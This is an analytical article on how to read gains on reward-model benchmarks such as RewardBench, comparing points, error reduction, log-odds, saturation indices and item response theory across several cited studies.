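A rise from 96.9 to 98.4 on Chat is a gain of 1.5 points and removes nearly half of the remaining errors. The better description depends on the question, and the choice matters most when comparing categories of different difficulty.

Error reduction is the share of the old model's errors that disappears, $(p_2-p_1)/(1-p_1)$. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The next table shows the score that a model starting at 76.8, ArmoRM's score on Chat Hard, would need for an equal gain on each scale.

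| Scale | From 96.9 to 98.4 | Equal gain from 76.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 1.5 | 78.3 |
| Error reduction | 48% | 88.0 |
| Log-odds | 0.68 | 86.7 |

Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many more answers the reward model will rank correctly, because they count each corrected error equally, however few remain. Error reduction suits a developer who cares about the remaining failures, but it treats gains and losses unequally. Going from 96.9% to 98.4% removes 48% of the errors, and going back increases them by 94%. Log-odds treat a gain and the reverse loss as equal in size, but they assume that a fixed improvement in the model multiplies its odds of success by the same factor in every category. This holds only if the items within a category are about equally difficult.

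None of the three scales accounts for sampling error. The Chat gain in the table is about five pairs, which probably would not be statistically significant under McNemar's test. The Chat Hard gain is the same in log-odds, but it is 45 pairs, far more than sampling error would explain.

A method can also help strong models less both in points and as a share of their remaining shortfall. Shah attached worked examples to users' stated preferences and measured how well three language models followed those preferences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain was 0.094 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.029 for GPT-4o and 0.002 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Llama started at 0.710 and Claude at 0.954, the examples removed about 32% of Llama's shortfall from a perfect score and about 4% of Claude's. But Claude already had a perfect score on 35 of the 47 tasks, and the other 12 are too few to show whether the examples had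 stopped helping.

Reward models give a clearer example of how the scale changes the picture. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used training data in which annotators had stated how much better one answer was, on a seven-level scale. Existing methods turn these levels into hand-picked margins or weights. The researchers instead had the reward model learn thresholds between the levels, and compared three versions of this idea with three older losses. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2, the six losses produced these ranges on RewardBench:

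| Category | Lowest | Highest | Range in points | Range in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.1 | 96.1 | 5.0 | 0.88 |
| Chat Hard | 58.1 | 72.8 | 14.7 | 0.66 |
| Safety | 68.9 | 89.7 | 20.8 | 1.37 |
| Reasoning | 61.0 | 80.4 | 19.4 | 0.96 |

The choice of loss seems to matter three times as much for Chat Hard as for Chat when measured in points, but it matters more for Chat when measured in log-odds. The number of wrong pairs in Chat ranges from 14 to 32.

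Near the ceiling, wrong labels badly distort error reduction and log-odds. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong in both categories and the models judge those pairs as well as any others. The rise from 96.9 to 98.4 then means that true errors fall from 2.1% to 0.6%, a reduction of 71% instead of 48%, and the gain in log-odds is 1.27 instead of 0.68. For the rise from 76.8 to 86.7, the same correction changes the error reduction only from 43% to 45% and the gain in log-odds from 0.68 to 0.71. The gains in points barely change in either case.

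The distortion can also go the other way. One percent of Chat is only three or four pairs, so most of a model's 1.5-point gain could come from learning to agree with wrong labels, which makes the model worse. Land and Bikel found such agreement in one of the leading Skywork models. When accuracy is above about 97%, a developer is better off reading the few remaining errors than converting them to another scale.

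### Saturation and stagnation

The methods so far compare two models. To judge whether a whole benchmark still separates the best ones, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues, defines a saturation index. It compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth best $s_5$:

$$S=\exp\left(-\frac{(s_1-s_5)^2}{SE^2}\right),\qquad SE^2=\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

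The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

In an early RewardBench top twenty from 2024, the index for the five best scores in each category is about 0.84 for Chat and 0.49 for Chat Hard. Both values are higher for the six leading 2024 models compared earlier, from ArmoRM to INF-ORM. Their five best Chat scores range from 95.8 to 97.5, for an index of 0.92, and their five best Chat Hard scores range from 85.7 to 91.4, for an index of 0.71. Chat Hard was also approaching its ceiling, though it was still further from it than Chat.

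These values depend heavily on the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$. Akhtar and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. But under this rule Chat's 358 pairs count as 19, and ArmoRM's standard error would rise from 0.9 to 4.0 points on Chat and from 2.0 to 9.1 points on Chat Hard.

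If the index is computed with the actual number of items $n$ instead of its square root, it equals the original value raised to the power $\sqrt n$. For the early top twenty, it drops from 0.84 to about 0.04 on Chat and from 0.49 to practically zero on Chat Hard. The gap between first and fifth place is then 1.8 standard errors on Chat and 3.9 on Chat Hard. By the usual threshold of 1.96, the leading models were indistinguishable on Chat but different on Chat Hard, whereas with the square root they would count as indistinguishable on both.

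Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by switching to the full number of items and by ignoring test size altogether. The order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with rank correlations of about 0.9, but only about a fifth kept the same label (such as "high" or "moderate"). The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for declaring one saturated.

They also looked for properties associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Private test sets were not associated with less saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one. Larger tests had lower saturation values, partly because the formula includes test size. If scores stayed the same, quadrupling the number of items would lower a value of 0.84 to 0.71.

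The index cannot show how close the scores are to the ceiling, because it uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues therefore distinguish saturation from stagnation. The leading models are statistically indistinguishable in both, but they are near the highest attainable score only in saturation. Afsharrad and colleagues' results on RM-Bench include a small example of stagnation. On Code, the six Llama models trained on HelpSteer2 all scored between 49.7 and 52.3, about what guessing would give, and their five best scores have an index of 0.99. Better judges score well above 60 on the same items, so changing the loss function had stopped making a difference while the category still had plenty of headroom.

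*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sorted benchmarks by task and found that the mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores, whereas most writing benchmarks levelled off far below the maximum. According to Majumdar, this is because the best answer in writing depends partly on information missing from the prompt, such as the reader's taste, which no model can recover. That would make the plateau a noise ceiling, but it could also be a weakness that future models will overcome, and the index would be the same in either case. If a reward-model category has stopped at 70%, measuring how much informed people agree on its labels would help to tell the two apart.

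### Gains reported in 2026

Harder benchmarks tend to produce bigger gains in points, but *RM-OPD* shows why this doesn't always mean that a method helps most with hard problems. Its method trains separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, then trains a single judge to imitate all three. The paper compares this single judge with one trained on the three kinds of data mixed together.

| Base model | Benchmark | Mixed training | RM-OPD | Gain in points | Errors removed |
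|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RewardBench | 89.1 | 91.5 | 2.3 | 22% |
| | RewardBench 2 | 61.6 | 69.1 | 7.4 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RewardBench | 89.5 | 91.6 | 2.1 | 20% |
| | RewardBench 2 | 68.6 | 74.7 | 6.1 | 19% |

The averages cover safety, mathematics and code on RewardBench, and safety and mathematics on RewardBench 2. The gain in points is about three times as large on RewardBench 2, but the method removed about a fifth of the errors each time.

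The two RewardBench 2 gains behind the Qwen average also differ in certainty. Safety rose by 7.8 points on 450 items, nearly three standard errors of the difference. Math rose by 7.1 points on 183 items, or 1.4 standard errors. A paired test might give convincing evidence of the Math gain, but the published scores alone do not.

*RM-OPD* also tracks the DeepSeek-based judge as its training data grows from mathematics alone to mathematics and code, and then to all three domains. The judge's RewardBench mathematics score fell from 96.4 to 94.0 and then to 92.6, while its Safety score went from 68.9 to 68.0 and then to 82.2. From the first stage to the last, Safety gained 13.2 points and mathematics lost 3.8, but mathematics errors rose from 16 to 33, and in log-odds the mathematics loss (0.76) is about as large as the Safety gain (0.73). Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on what the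 judge will be used for. The dip in Safety between the first two stages amounts to only seven pairs out of 740.

Afsharrad and colleagues' learned thresholds are harder to assess. Their preferred version had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of base model and training data, and one of those leads was only 0.2 points. They also report that it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The category scores for the same base model and data imply more than 350 errors on the full benchmark, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs or different items.

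The average margin on wrongly ranked pairs fell even more, from 3.8 to 0.5 with the new model. This comparison means little unless both models' scores have a similar spread. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by ten would shrink its error margins by 90% without changing any rankings.

### What easy categories still detect

*VERA* gives the strongest reason to keep reporting categories that look easy. It starts with judges built on the 8B and 14B Qwen3 models, already trained on a general set of judgements, and updates them on five batches of Chatbot Arena votes. The method uses the judge's internal activations to estimate how reliable each verdict is, and gives more weight to correcting the unreliable ones. Scores rose on all four of the study's main test sets, with the largest rise on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where the 14B judge went from 55.0 to 70.2.

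On RewardBench 2, the 8B judge improved in five categories and collapsed in the sixth.

| Category | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.0 | 56.0 | +4.0 | +0.16 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 30.8 | 35.0 | +4.2 | +0.19 |
| Math | 66.5 | 70.0 | +3.5 | +0.16 |
| Safety | 81.4 | 50.4 | −31.1 | −1.46 |
| Focus | 76.9 | 84.5 | +7.6 | +0.49 |
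| Ties | 93.5 | 95.5 | +2.0 | +0.40 |
| Mean | 66.9 | 65.2 | −1.7 | |

The 14B judge's Safety score fell 23.8 points, from 81.1 to 57.3, yet its mean score rose by 0.3. A developer who looked only at that mean and the four main test sets would have concluded that the update had worked. The study scores Ties by simple accuracy, so its means are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

Each figure averages three training runs. The 8B judge's Safety score has a standard deviation of less than one point across the runs, so the collapse is consistent. The Arena data may be part of the cause. Ordinary DPO on Arena preferences also lowered Safety, by five or six points. That training had no dedicated safety component, and people voting in casual conversations seldom favor a refusal.

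The agreement between runs is weaker evidence for the small gains. The 8B judge's scores on Precise Instruction Following had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across runs, but every run was tested on the same 160 items. The 4.2-point gain corresponds to fewer than seven items, and more training runs cannot show how the judge would do on a different set.

Hard categories have a floor near the guessing rate that limits how far scores can fall, just as the ceiling in easy categories limits how far they can rise. The damage from the update was visible in Safety because the judge had started at 81.4%, or about 366 of 450 items correct, which left plenty of room to fall. On Precise Instruction Following, it had started only six points above the 25% guessing rate, so even if the update had destroyed the skill completely, the score would have fallen by only about ten items.

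Scores near the ceiling are also the most precise. A model that scores 97% on Safety has a standard error of 0.8 points. If an update breaks six items and fixes none, the 1.3-point drop is statistically significant under McNemar's test. When the leading models reach the top of a category, it is therefore more useful for detecting regressions than for measuring further progress.

The same arithmetic applies to the repair of the 8B judge. Training on examples chosen by the reliability estimate brought its accuracy on 180 held-out Safety items back to 86.9%, while training on the same number of random examples brought it to 80.6%. The recovery is clear in both cases, but the 6.3-point difference between them is 11 items, or 1.6 standard errors of the difference, so it could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation given that the chosen examples had a similar advantage, 6.5 points,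 with the 14B judge.

### Item response theory

All the measures above treat the items in a category as interchangeable. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes its simplest form, the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The Rasch formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with an item in place of the second answer. If all the items in a category were equally difficult, a gain in log-odds would equal the gain in ability.

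The share of models that fail an item is a crude measure of its difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that difficulty also depends on which models fail. An item that only weak models fail is easier than one that the same number of strong models fail.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) gives a fuller version of the formula:

$$P=c+(1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

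Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. The discrimination $a$ measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models, and $c$ is the guessing rate, which would be 50% for a preference pair and 25% for a choice among four answers.

The theory also yields a measure of how much an item contributes to the estimate of a model's ability. As *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, an item contributes most when its discrimination is high and its difficulty matches the ability in question. With the formula above and $a=1$, the contribution is

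$$\left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2\frac{1-P}{P}$$

A preference pair provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an 81% chance of getting it right. Such a pair provides as much information as about three pairs that the model gets right 97% of the time, or about 15 at 99.4%, the best Chat score of 2024. For items with four answers, the peak is at 68%, and an item at the peak provides 1.7 times as much information as the best possible pair, which is another argument for RewardBench 2's four-answer format. The link between difficulty and information also fits what happened with *VERA*, since items that provide almost no information about a leading model provide a lot about a damaged one.

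Items of similar difficulty can still differ in discrimination, or how sharply they separate models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a few items in WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, separate models sharply while most barely do. It found much less variation among the items in SimpleSafety. A short test of well-chosen items could therefore replace all of WMDP-Bio but would save little testing on SimpleSafety.

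So far, the theory's main use on reward-model benchmarks has been Land and Bikel's search for wrong labels, which amounts to a search for items with negative discrimination. Others have applied the theory to judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats different wordings of a judge's prompt as the test items and the quality of the judged answer as the ability, then checks whether all the wordings measure the same quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* compares which cases remain unexpectedly hard for human annotators and for judges. Comparing gains would require a common scale of ability for reward models in each category, which neither paper provides.

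Reward-model benchmarks also fit the theory's assumptions poorly. Math was the easiest category of RewardBench 2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but among the hardest for the Skywork classifier, so a single ability cannot describe both models, and each category needs its own estimate. A guessing rate of 50% rules out scores like GPT-3.5 Turbo's 14.9% on the Neighbor pairs, where the model was misled rather than guessing. Many leading reward models also share a base model or training data. Twenty failures on the same item by closely related models are weaker evidence of its difficulty than twenty independent failures, but the standard formulas count them equally.

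### Comparing models on items they all solve

When all the leading models get an item right, they receive the same score, though they may have reached the answer in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether those differences predict results on harder items. It covers language models in general, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

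The researchers recreated saturation with older models. For each half-year, they took the items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and kept only correct solutions to them. A method had to predict each new model's ability, as measured by item response theory, on the remaining, harder items. The baseline gave every new model the average ability of the older ones.

Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the baseline had a mean squared error of 1.37. The error was 0.86 using simple features such as length, and 1.01 when a language model graded each solution separately. It was lowest, at 0.26, when a language model compared two correct solutions and picked the one that showed more ability. This comparison method worked best in coding, where it reduced the error from 2.14 to 0.14. In science and mathematics, its improvement over the baseline was not statistically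 significant.

The method failed when a new kind of model appeared. It badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 when it compared them with earlier models. Its squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for ordinary models of the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. In four of the ten half-year periods tested in mathematics and science, the comparisons did no better than the baseline.

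Something similar should be possible for generative judges, because they explain their verdicts. The reasons Lai and colleagues' two judges gave for their correct choices already showed a difference that did not appear in their benchmark scores. A classifier gives no explanation, so when two classifiers both get a pair right, the only other information is the gap between the scores each gives the two answers. Those gaps can be compared only after adjusting for the spread of each model's scores.
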